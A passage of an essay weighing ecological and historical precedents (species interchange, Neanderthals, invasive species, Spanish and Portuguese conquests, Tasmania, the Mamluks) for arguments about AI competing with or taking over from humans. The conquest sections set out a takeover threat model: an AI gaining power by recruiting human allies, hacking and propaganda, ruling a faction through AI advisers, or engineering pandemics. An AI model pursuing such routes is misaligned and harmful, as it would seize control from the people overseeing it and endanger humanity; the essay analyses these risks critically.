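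Moravec got several details wrong. Many of South America's native mammals were placentals too, including its sloths, armadillos, monkeys and hoofed animals. The exchange took millions of years, and some animals crossed before the land bridge was complete, as *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2025) points out. Animals also went in both directions, with ground sloths, armadillos and porcupines moving north.

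North American mammals did much better in South America than South American mammals did in the north. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange*, used almost 20,000 fossil finds to test four possible explanations: northern mammals crossed more often, they produced more new kinds after arriving, southern natives died out faster, or the north had more kinds of mammal available to cross.

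Mammals crossed at about the same rate in both directions. Since 2.6 million years ago, when the exchange was at its busiest, an estimated 0.65 crossings per genus (a group of closely related species) went south every million years and 0.60 went north, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Immigrants did not diversify significantly faster in the south either. The big difference was in earlier extinctions. Between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, South America's native genera died out at nearly twice the rate of North America's, and their number fell by 52%, against 25% in the north. This left fewer southern mammals to move north.

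Nobody has established why so many South American mammals died out. The climate in the south was becoming cooler and drier, and a meteorite hit the Argentine Pampas at about the time over a third of the region's genera disappeared. For the native hoofed animals, Carrillo and colleagues find predation by northern carnivores more plausible than competition with northern grazers, because the natives had not evolved alongside such predators. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar 2020), Carrillo calls the usual story that southern species were less competitive "oversimplified". He expects that several causes worked together, perhaps including diseases the newcomers brought.

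Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti found in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* (2022) that the sparassodonts, southern predators related to the marsupials, began to die out faster than new species formed about 17 million years ago, long before northern carnivores arrived. Competition with those carnivores therefore can't have started the decline, though the sparassodonts look like the best case for it, since one of them, *Thylacosmilus*, had sabre teeth much like those of the northern cat *Smilodon*.

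*No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compares the climates in which the sabre-tooths lived. On a scale from 0 to 1, the climates of *Thylacosmilus* and the more widespread South American *Smilodon* species overlapped by only 0.1. The overlap with another *Smilodon* species was larger, at 0.34, but nobody has found that species in Argentina, where *Thylacosmilus* lived. The comparison used just 28 fossil records, and a shared climate is only a rough guide to whether two animals hunted the same prey. A commentary in The Conversation makes the stronger claim that the supposed competitors probably never met and that northern carnivores moved into territory that was already vacant.

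Most of the fossils come from temperate lowlands, so competition may have mattered more in the tropics, where the record is thin. But the mammals alive today don't suggest that one side overwhelmed the other. About 45% of South America's mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, so more than half do not. In North America, 37% descend from southern immigrants if Central America is included and 10% if it isn't. *Two major ecological shifts shaped 60 million years of ungulate faunal evolution* (2025) reports that the exchange also increased the variety of ecological roles among large herbivores on both continents. The case can't support Moravec's "almost never", though northern predators may have driven many native species to extinction.

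### Neanderthals

The Neanderthals are a closer match for the worry about AI, because they and modern humans were both intelligent, social hunters who wanted the same game and caves. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. The timing suggests that our ancestors contributed to their disappearance, but researchers disagree about how.

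The climate scientist Axel Timmermann argues in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020) that competition with modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. He simulated the two populations spreading, competing and interbreeding through the changing climate of the last ice age. Sudden climate shifts and interbreeding had only small effects in his model. The Neanderthals died out at about the right time only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Timmermann assumed this advantage, so his simulation indicates roughly how large it would have to be, but evidence that it existed has to come from archaeology. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed that evidence in *Neandertal Demise* (2014) and found little support for the many claims that Neanderthals were inferior in technology, hunting or thought.

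*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Krist Vaesen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Neanderthals could have died out without competition from modern humans. It simulated populations of between 50 and 5,000 people over 10,000 years, using data from living hunter-gatherers. Inbreeding alone eliminated only the smallest population. Inbreeding combined with Allee effects, the difficulties that members of small groups have in finding mates and helping one another, could eliminate populations of up to 1,000. With random swings in births, deaths and the sex ratio added as well, even the largest population could die out. So a small enough Neanderthal population might have disappeared even if its members were as capable as modern humans and never met any.

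Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) reached a similar conclusion using a model in which neither Neanderthals nor modern humans have an advantage, but modern humans keep arriving from a larger population in Africa. Bands die out at random and neighbouring bands take their places, until modern humans have eventually replaced the Neanderthals.

Ancient DNA supports the idea that Neanderthals were few and scattered. Liming Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that their long-term breeding population was only about 2,400. Ludovic Slimak and colleagues (2024) described a late Neanderthal from southern France whose lineage had apparently exchanged no genes with other Neanderthals for some 50,000 years. DNA also shows that Neanderthals and modern humans had children together over several thousand years, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry 1–2% Neanderthal DNA. Part of the apparent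 replacement was therefore a large population absorbing a small one.

Modern humans did not always succeed. The group that lived at Ranis in Germany about 45,000 years ago has no known living descendants. Much earlier, other groups had reached the eastern Mediterranean but died out or withdrew, and Neanderthals later lived in some of the same places.

Competition probably contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, but the models show that several combinations of causes would have been enough, and archaeologists can't yet tell which one occurred. Their extinction is a less alarming precedent because there were so few of them. Inbreeding or a run of bad luck with births would not endanger eight billion people unless something else had already killed nearly all of them.

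### Introduced species

People have carried thousands of species to new places, which gives ecologists far more cases to study than the fossil record does, often with known dates. The ecologist Mark Davis reviewed the evidence in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) and concluded that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction. Newcomers often reduced the numbers of natives that used the same resources, but the natives usually survived somewhere. Predators, diseases and habitat damage were much more dangerous, especially on islands and in lakes.

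Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in *Species invasions and extinction* (2008) that about 2,000 introduced plant species had established themselves in the wild in New Zealand, roughly doubling the number of plant species there, while only three native plants were known to have died out. Introduced predators have a much worse record. In *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (2016), Tim Doherty and colleagues linked introduced mammals such as cats, rats and foxes to 142 extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles, 58% of modern extinctions in those groups.

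Even with predators, it can be hard to prove what caused a particular extinction. In Australia, Arian Wallach and Erick Lundgren questioned the evidence that cats and foxes wiped out native mammals. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) reanalyses their data and puts the average last sighting of a lost species 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes did. For every extinct species in the data, the best estimate of the last sighting falls after cats arrived, though the pattern for foxes is less consistent. This order doesn't prove that cats were responsible, since farmers, livestock and rabbits were spreading too. But in each district of New South Wales, bettongs, small relatives of the kangaroo, disappeared within five years of the fox's arrival, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

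Competition can still push a species out of most of its range. Since people released American grey squirrels in Britain in the 1870s, greys have replaced native red squirrels across most of England and Wales. Greys digest acorns better and reach higher densities in broadleaved woods. They also carry squirrelpox, which barely affects them but kills reds. In 2006, Steven Rushton and colleagues estimated that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where the virus was present. Reds do best in conifer forests, where the small seeds suit them but not greys. The model would predict this pattern for two species whose needs partly overlap, but it leaves out the damage done by disease.

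The shortage of extinctions through competition may also be misleading, because competition is slow. A tree can live for centuries in a wood where none of its seedlings survive. Ecologists call extinctions that are under way but not yet complete an extinction debt. In a 2016 review of plant invasions, Paul Downey and David Richardson found no convincing case of introduced plants alone driving a native plant extinct, but they found many native plants that were already partway to extinction. Davis's finding is therefore good evidence that competition rarely eliminates a species within a century or two, but much weaker evidence about the long run.

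### AI as an invasive species

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an invasive species is a better comparison for AI than a predator. A predator needs its prey and would harm itself by hunting it to extinction. It also occupies a different niche from its prey, whereas developers design AI systems to occupy ours "by doing things traditionally done by humans". When an invader has large structural advantages, the native species tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives. They add that humans are now causing a mass extinction without intending to.

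Two strengths of the comparison are that it doesn't require the newcomer to be malicious and that people often bring in the invader themselves, for a purpose. In 1977, for example, officials released a predatory snail on the Pacific island of Moorea to control another introduced snail that was eating crops. Within about ten years, the predator had wiped out nearly all of the island's native tree snails.

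However, that snail was a predator, like most of the introduced animals that have caused extinctions. If AI resembles a typical introduced competitor, history suggests that humans would lose ground but survive for a long time. Anyone who uses the comparison to predict human extinction has to argue that AI would be a far stronger competitor than the grey squirrel or would act more like a predator. Predators are also more dangerous than the contrast with competitors suggests, because a predator with plenty of other food can eat a rare species to extinction, as cats living on rabbits can do to small native mammals.

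Another problem with the word "niche" is that it covers what a species needs as well as what it does. AI systems increasingly do what humans do, but they don't compete with humans for food, just as dishwashers didn't when they took over a human task. How much AI and humans would compete depends on the resources each needs.

### What humans and AI would compete for

Humans and AI both need energy, though in different forms. A human body runs on about 100 watts, all from food, so eight billion people need about 0.8 trillion watts, or about 4% of the energy the world uses. The rest goes to uses such as heating, transport and factories. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and only part of that was for AI. At present, competition for energy affects people mostly by raising electricity bills near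 data centres.

Machines can't eat wheat, but they could still compete with people for food indirectly. American distillers, for example, turn more than a third of the country's maize crop into fuel for cars.

Data centres take up very little land, but producing their energy could eventually take up a lot. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. Solar farms that deliver an average of 10 watts per square metre could supply all of it from about 2 million square kilometres, a little over 1% of the world's land. If energy use then grew by 10% a year, the solar farms would cover all the land on Earth in about 45 years. This illustrates how a small overlap in land use can become a large one when one side keeps growing. It isn't a forecast, since growth may stop or move elsewhere.

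Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI able to build in space could get far more energy there. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that such an AI still wouldn't leave Earth its share, just as a billionaire with $170 billion won't give you $77 merely because it is a tiny part of his fortune. This is a good reply to the claim that abundance alone guarantees generosity. But a billionaire doesn't usually take $77 from you either. How well the comparison supports Yudkowsky depends on whether the AI would need to make a special effort to take Earth's sunlight or to leave it, and on what else the AI cares about.

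**Chips.** People don't need chips to live in the way they need food, but hospitals, cars and phones depend on them. Consumers already compete with AI data centres for chips. In December 2025 the memory manufacturer Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers, citing demand from AI data centres. Here companies run by people were outbidding other people to get chips for AI. Still, it worked much as Moravec described in a passage Joy quotes, where robot industries compete for matter, energy and space and incidentally push prices beyond human reach.

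The overlap is greatest in paid work, because developers are trying to build systems that can do whatever people are paid for. For most people, work is also how they get everything else, so an AI that has no use for bread can still deprive someone of bread by taking their job. Economists correctly point out that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by specialising in what they are least bad at, but this principle, called comparative advantage, doesn't guarantee any particular wage. If a machine can do an hour's work for ten cents of electricity, and there are enough machines, nobody will pay a human much more than ten cents for the same work.

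Unlike squirrels, people can own land, and ownership affects who is displaced. When someone bids up the price of land, landowners get richer, but renters may have to leave. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landowners in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants to make room for sheep, which brought in more money per acre. Moravec himself thought that taxes on robot industries could support humans "in high style", perhaps for a long while. In the model, property rights and taxes can keep a₂₁ low even when both sides want the same things, but only while somebody has the power to enforce those rights and taxes, which is outside ecology.

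An AI doesn't need breathable air, vegetables, sleep or a mild climate, so it wouldn't compete with people for them. But it would also have no need of its own to preserve them. Oxygen corrodes metal, and all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. A large enough industry could make the Earth worse for people without taking anything they use.

### Mutualism and indifference

The same equations can describe species that help each other. If a₁₂ and a₂₁ are negative, each population adds to the other's room instead of using it up. With the earlier carrying capacities of 1,000 and 800, setting both to −0.2 gives stable populations of about 1,208 and 1,042, more than either species could reach alone. This is mutualism. (If the benefits are too strong, the model has both populations growing for ever, which is one of its known faults.)

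Mutualism can occur even when one species could easily kill the other. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk calmly among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, although they would be easy prey. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts when among the monkeys, compared with 25% when alone. A wolf that ate a baby gelada would presumably lose access to the herd.

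Humans and AI systems are in something like a mutualism now. People build the chips, supply the power and repair the machines because the systems are useful to them. Bengio and colleagues accept that such arrangements are possible, but doubt that they would survive a large imbalance of power. An arrangement can also end without a struggle when a substitute appears, as the honeyguides' partnership with people can. Around 1915 there were about 26 million horses and mules on American farms and roads, because people needed them and grew their feed. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over the work, there were about 3 million. People bred fewer horses and used the feed land for something else, though they had nothing against the animals.

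When people protect a species because it is useful to them, that doesn't protect other species. People keep tens of millions of hives of honeybees and treat them for disease, but the rusty patched bumblebee, a wild American species that also pollinates crops, has disappeared from most of its range. If advanced AI had a use for some people, such as skilled technicians, this wouldn't necessarily protect the rest.

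Most pairs of species barely interact. Humans neither help nor fight the vast majority of plankton, and we mostly just avoid jellyfish. Because most pairs have nothing to compete for, the rarity of disasters among them is little evidence about a pair that does. Some people nonetheless cite that rarity to argue that a disaster between AI and humans is unlikely. A fairer sample would contain only species that share important resources and differ greatly in power. It would include red and grey squirrels as well as geladas and wolves, but nobody has counted how such cases usually turn out.

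Indifference can also end as the stronger side becomes more capable. For most of history, people had no effect on the worms, sponges and sea cucumbers that live four kilometres down on the Pacific floor. Many of these animals live on or among potato-sized lumps of metal ore. Mining companies want the nickel and cobalt inside, and they now have machines that can collect the lumps.

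## How small European forces conquered large empires

In the sixteenth century, Spanish and Portuguese commanders repeatedly recruited one local group to fight another, which helped forces of a few hundred men bring down states of millions. Their victories bear on premise 1 of the argument from conquest, because they suggest that a capability gap may not have to be very large for one side to conquer the other.

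### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues against a common picture of how an AI takeover would have to work. On that picture, an AI can take over the world only if it is more powerful than everyone else combined. An AI that starts out in a laboratory, with hardly any money or equipment, would then need almost godlike technology. Kokotajlo, who was working at AI Impacts when he wrote the essay, offers three counterexamples: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, despite four handicaps:

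- It starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power.
- Its technology and its strategic and diplomatic skill are better than its opponents', but not by much.
- It knows very little about the place it is invading.
- Its members are busy fighting one another.

So a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people often think, at least in mildly favourable circumstances. Kokotajlo thinks it might need only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence and propaganda, and no new physical technology. It also wouldn't have to look like a war between humans and machines. One group of humans could defeat another with the help of AI advisers that, by the end, really ruled the winning group.

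These conquests bear on whether an AI takeover could succeed, but they give no reason to expect an AI to attempt one. Cortés and Pizarro already wanted gold, land and titles when they set sail, and Kokotajlo assumes that the AI would also have some motive.

Kokotajlo doesn't think that technology fully explains the Europeans' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, although they would have known the country far better than he did. He guesses that the Europeans also had more relevant experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades. An AI would have no experience of taking over a world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that.

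Kokotajlo warned readers that he was not a historian and had only read Wikipedia. The history is more complicated than his account, especially in Mexico.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He soon set out for Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of up to 200,000 people. Three allied cities ran the empire. They took tribute from several million people, many of whom resented them, but mostly left local rulers in place.

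The small state of Tlaxcala had held out against the Aztec empire for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), an essay by the archaeologist David Carballo, describes how the Tlaxcalans and their Otomi neighbours fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before Tlaxcala's leaders decided to join them. The Tlaxcalans gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat. Later accounts of the first meeting differ. A Tlaxcalan history shows local people presenting Cortés with turkeys, while an Otomi map shows horsemen cutting off people's heads.

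In November the emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan. By the usual account, they soon took him hostage and governed through him for months. The historian Matthew Restall doubts this in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). Much of the story comes from Cortés's letters to the king of Spain. Cortés had permission to explore but not to conquer, so he had a reason to claim that he had already won an empire.

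In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez and added the survivors to his army. While he was away, the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. On the night of 30 June, Cortés and his allies fought their way out, losing hundreds of Spaniards and probably more than a thousand Tlaxcalans. The Tlaxcalans could have killed the remaining Spaniards but took them in.

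Narváez's ships had also brought smallpox. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) traces its spread from the coast in April or May to Tenochtitlan in September or October. By early December it had killed the new emperor, Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out and had been in power for 80 days. It also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had argued for standing by Cortés. So many chiefs were dying that people wanted Cortés to name their successors, he told the king.

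Over the following months Cortés won over or defeated the towns around the lake, often one at a time. His shipbuilder assembled thirteen small warships to control the water, and at the end of May 1521 the coalition began a siege that lasted 75 days. Kokotajlo puts the attackers at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000.

The allies could leave, and at one point many did. Restall's essay *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) describes a battle in late June in which the Aztec defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, about a tenth of the company. After the Aztecs executed the captives on top of the main temple, tens of thousands of allies went home. They returned in July, when the starving defenders were retreating to one district of the city. The last emperor, Cuauhtémoc,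 surrendered on 13 August.

### Who conquered Mexico?

Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) disputes the idea that a handful of exceptional adventurers defeated the Aztecs. Restall calculates that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. Most of the rest were Nahuas, who spoke the Aztecs' language, and many had been subjects of the empire until that year. A review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complains that Restall sometimes argues against straw men, since few modern readers believe the cruder myths. But "500 men conquered Mexico" is still a common summary, including in discussions of AI.

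Spanish records make it look as if small European forces conquered large empires on their own. Spanish veterans wrote reports of their service to win rewards from the crown, and *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* notes that they deliberately understated the native forces. The Tlaxcalans, who also wanted rewards, replied with a picture history in which their warriors rescue the wounded Cortés during the siege of Tenochtitlan.

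On Kokotajlo's figures, the two armies at Tenochtitlan were about the same size, and Spaniards made up only about 1% of the winning side. The puzzle is how they ended up in charge of it. Kokotajlo moved towards this view in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, where he describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you. The newcomer starts small, and each victory brings in allies for the next battle. Restall's evidence fits this account much better than it fits the old story of Spanish heroism.

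The two still disagree about how quickly the Spaniards took control. Restall writes that when Cuauhtémoc surrendered, the native states of Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were best placed to dominate the region, and the 1,000 Spaniards were very far from controlling Mexico. Campaigns in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years, and native soldiers still outnumbered Spanish ones. He dates the conquest period from 1517 to 1547.

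Carballo thinks the allies misunderstood what they were joining. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually took tribute from the losers and left their government and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect an empire that wanted to rule people directly. They did gain from the alliance. They kept partial self-government for the rest of the century and fought in Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. They owed the Aztecs no loyalty, though some people in Mexico later called them traitors.

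A reader of Kokotajlo's follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, objected that Spanish control took a very long time to become real. Kokotajlo answered that the important date is when the losers no longer have a realistic chance to drive the invaders out. That seems the right date to worry about with AI too, but it probably had not arrived in August 1521. Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco could together have raised enough men to overwhelm 1,000 tired Spaniards, but saw no need to because they had just won a war alongside them.

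### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Peru fits Kokotajlo's argument better. Pizarro marched into the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor a few years earlier, and his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca. There the Spaniards, with no large native army to help them, ambushed him, killed thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants and took him prisoner.

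Atahualpa gave orders from captivity, and his officials obeyed them for months while the Spaniards collected a ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro then had him killed and took the capital, Cuzco, with help from Incas who had opposed Atahualpa in the civil war. He installed Atahualpa's half-brother, Manco Inca, as a puppet ruler.

Manco rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco, but they could not retake it. The Spaniards inside had fewer than 1,000 native allies at first and more than 4,000 later, after two of Manco's brothers changed sides. Manco retreated to the forested hills, where his successors ruled a small independent state until 1572. The Spaniards did not secure the empire until then, forty years after they had captured the emperor in an afternoon.

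Ignorance cost the Incas a great deal. Before reading a long history of the conquests, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions about what he would find, and his results include several on this point. He concluded that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, whereas Pizarro had talked to Cortés beforehand. In his view Atahualpa made three mistakes that someone familiar with the Aztecs' fate would have avoided. He let the strangers past his forts, he came to the meeting with unarmed men, and once he was a prisoner his people kept obeying him. (Strictly, the third mistake was theirs.)

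Albuquerque, by contrast, wanted to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and he usually had about 1,000 European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Kokotajlo finds this case especially telling because Albuquerque's enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Albuquerque also had no epidemic to help him.

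Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. That year Albuquerque attacked Aden, the port that guarded the Red Sea, and failed to take it. The Portuguese never closed the Red Sea, so Asian and Arab merchants kept using it, and by the 1560s Venetians were again buying roughly as much pepper in Egypt as they had before the Portuguese arrived. Elsewhere the Portuguese profited by making merchants buy passes to sail, which was closer to running a protection racket than an empire.

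In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African states before the late eighteenth century. They came in small numbers, depended on local partners and often deferred to powerful rulers. They could dominate sea routes largely because the great Asian states cared about land and people and were fairly indifferent to the sea. The Portuguese did badly when they provoked a state that took them seriously. Chinese fleets defeated them in 1521 and 1522, and they later traded at Macau with Chinese permission and paid rent.

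If Sharman is right, Albuquerque mostly took things that the strongest states in the region did not much want, although the sultan of Malacca lost his city. That would make Portuguese conquest in the Indian Ocean a weak precedent for an AI taking over the world, because the AI would have to take things that powerful governments care about a great deal.

### The dispute about disease

Matthew Barnett objected to Kokotajlo's essay soon after it appeared, arguing that the American empires fell mainly because of diseases to which Europeans were largely immune. He cited estimates that these diseases killed 90% to 95% of the native population of the Americas. As further evidence, he pointed to Africa, where people had long lived with Old World diseases and Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. He thought the real lesson for AI was about pandemics, including ones an AI might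 engineer.

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He added that even a 90% loss would not change much. If a small force could take over a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease, adjusting for the deaths would lower that to 1,000 times, which is still startling. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than 10% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses and it more or less stops being a society.

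*Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, a 2024 review, estimates that the smallpox epidemic during the Spanish conquest killed between a fifth and a third of Mexico's people within six months. In *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (2002), Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues put that toll at 5 to 8 million. They attribute another 7 to 17 million deaths to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, which they think drought and forced labour made worse. Those later deaths help to explain why Spanish rule lasted, but they came too late to explain the fall of Tenochtitlan in 1521.

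Even the lower figure is uncertain, because nobody knows how many people lived in Mexico in 1519. The historian Francis Brooks argued that the first epidemic was mild, much like smallpox in Europe at the time. McCaa was at first sympathetic to this view but rejected it after checking the Spanish and Nahuatl sources. He concluded that the death rate was several times higher than in Europe, but lower than the 50% that some chroniclers reported.

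*Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* gives Peru's population as about 10 million in 1532 and 8.3 million around 1550, a fall of 17% during the main years of conquest. An epidemic had already struck before Pizarro arrived, however. The review shows no obvious bias toward playing down disease, since it also says that smallpox did more than Spanish strategy to bring down Tenochtitlan.

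Societies can survive death rates of 20% or 30%. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe, yet as far as he knew, no small bands of foreigners took over its kingdoms. The evidence better supports Barnett's point about the chain of command. A new Aztec emperor normally proved himself by raiding subject towns. McCaa notes that Cuitlahuac's sudden death left his young successor no time to do so, just when Cortés was drawing those towns away from the Aztecs. The epidemic killed lords on both sides, and Cortés, who was not ill, chose some of the replacements.

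Kokotajlo at first made a concession, adding "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He withdrew it after reading what he called three giant history books. One was by William Prescott, a nineteenth-century historian whose work a commenter thought badly out of date. Kokotajlo concluded from Prescott's book that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. One of his reasons was that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before the disease arrived, a claim Restall doubts.

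He should probably have kept the caveat. Both American empires were in serious trouble when they fell, and Albuquerque, who had no epidemic to help him, captured ports, not empires. The caveat doesn't weaken the argument much, since wars and political crises are common, and a powerful new technology might well cause one.

### Conquests that failed or took centuries

Kokotajlo expected readers to suspect him of cherry-picking his cases, and he rejected the charge in his essay. He argued that three great conquerors from one corner of Europe in one generation could hardly be a coincidence. He also said there were few failures to report, since the Americas had only two empires of that size and the world had only one Indian Ocean. He had found Albuquerque by guessing that a third such conqueror must exist and searching for him. The guess was a fair test of whether Cortés and Pizarro were flukes,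 but a search for conquerors misses the expeditions that failed. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that up to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved.

Some European expeditions starved, but others lost to the people they attacked. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors at Champotón killed about half of a Spanish expedition and fatally wounded its leader. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four made it back to Mexico. In Chile, the Mapuche killed Pedro de Valdivia in 1553. Their leader in that battle, Lautaro, had learned how Spaniards fought while working as Valdivia's groom.

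The Mapuche took up horses and long pikes. From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the Spaniards' most important advantage and thought the Aztecs could have done most to stop them by using pikes better. After killing a second governor in 1598, the Mapuche drove the Spaniards out of seven towns, and in 1641 Spain accepted the Biobío River as the border. The Mapuche stayed independent until Chile's army conquered them in the second half of the nineteenth century.

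Cortés and Pizarro benefited from the combination of a central government worth seizing and many people who hated it. Neither the Mapuche nor the Maya had a single ruler whose capture would bring down the rest. The Maya were more divided than the Aztecs, yet their last independent kingdom fell only in 1697, 176 years after the Aztecs, so division alone does not explain the Aztec defeat.

As late as the 1870s, Europeans held only about a tenth of Africa, partly because of disease. In Sierra Leone between 1817 and 1836, almost half the British soldiers died each year, mostly of fevers. Kokotajlo argued that this helps his case, because if malaria kept Europeans out, their military advantage was never fairly tested there. But African armies could also beat Europeans where malaria was not the problem. In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco with about 17,000 men, and he and most of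 his army were dead or captured after a single day's battle.

By 1914 Europeans controlled about 90% of Africa, thanks to quinine, steamships, much better guns and large numbers of African soldiers in their own armies. Ethiopia was the main exception. Emperor Menelik II had bought modern rifles and artillery from several European countries, including Italy. When Italy invaded, his army of around 100,000 destroyed an Italian army of about 17,000 at Adwa in 1896. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and won, but held the country for only five years.

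Japan learned even faster. Portuguese traders introduced guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making large numbers of them. The government expelled the Portuguese in the 1630s but kept following foreign news through Dutch and Chinese merchants at Nagasaki. The Dutch warned Japan about the American fleet before it arrived in 1853 to demand trade. Japan had to sign humiliating treaties, but it copied Western industry and armies, and defeated Russia in 1905. Kokotajlo suggests that this knowledge of the outside world helped Japan, although he doubts that it was the main reason.

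A few men overestimated what a small European force could do, with bad results. Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* describes a Spanish commander in Manila who, during a Chinese uprising in 1603, told his soldiers that 25 of them were enough for all of China. He led them against a much larger force and died in the attack.

Kokotajlo's claim is consistent with this longer list, because he only said that such conquests happen occasionally. The failures do rule out the stronger idea that a moderate advantage is usually enough. But they are less reassuring about an advantage that keeps growing, because most of the peoples who held out for centuries eventually lost to opponents far better equipped than the ones they had first beaten.

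### Tasmania

Tasmania, which Wells cites at the start of his novel, was conquered by colonists who came to outnumber the Aboriginal population, not by a small force. British colonists settled there in 1803, when perhaps 4,000 to 8,000 Aboriginal people lived on the island. By 1830 there were more than 20,000 colonists and about a million sheep, many of them grazing on the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. In the Black War of the 1820s and early 1830s, colonists killed hundreds of Aboriginal people, and Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists.

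In 1830 the governor sent over 2,000 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive the Aboriginal people out, but the men caught only two of them. A go-between, George Augustus Robinson, then talked most of the survivors into moving to a settlement on Flinders Island. Many died of disease there, and by 1847 only 47 were left. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend largely from women who had lived with sealers on other islands, and from one woman who survived the settlement.

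The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru were brutal, but they did not try to exterminate the population, because they wanted people to dig silver, grow food and pay tribute. Colonists in Tasmania, who wanted pasture and had convicts for labour, came close to exterminating the Aboriginal population. An AI seeking land and energy, with machines to do its work, would have more in common with the Tasmanian colonists than with the Spaniards.

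The British government did not plan to wipe out the Aboriginal Tasmanians. In 1830 the minister for the colonies warned that their extinction would leave a lasting stain on the government. But his letter took months to reach the colony, and shepherds on remote farms had little reason to heed it.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

The invaders discussed so far all came from outside, but developers build AI systems and put them to work. A closer historical match might be a force that seized power from the society that had trained and armed it, as happened in Egypt in 1250.

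Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of Turkic boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam and trained them as elite cavalry. Such slave soldiers were called mamluks. He trusted them more than his other troops because they had no families or lands in Egypt and owed everything to him. He died in November 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt that his mamluks then helped to defeat. His son Turanshah arrived to take the throne and began giving the best posts to his own followers. The mamluks killed him in May 1250. Mamluk commanders ruled Egypt until 1517.

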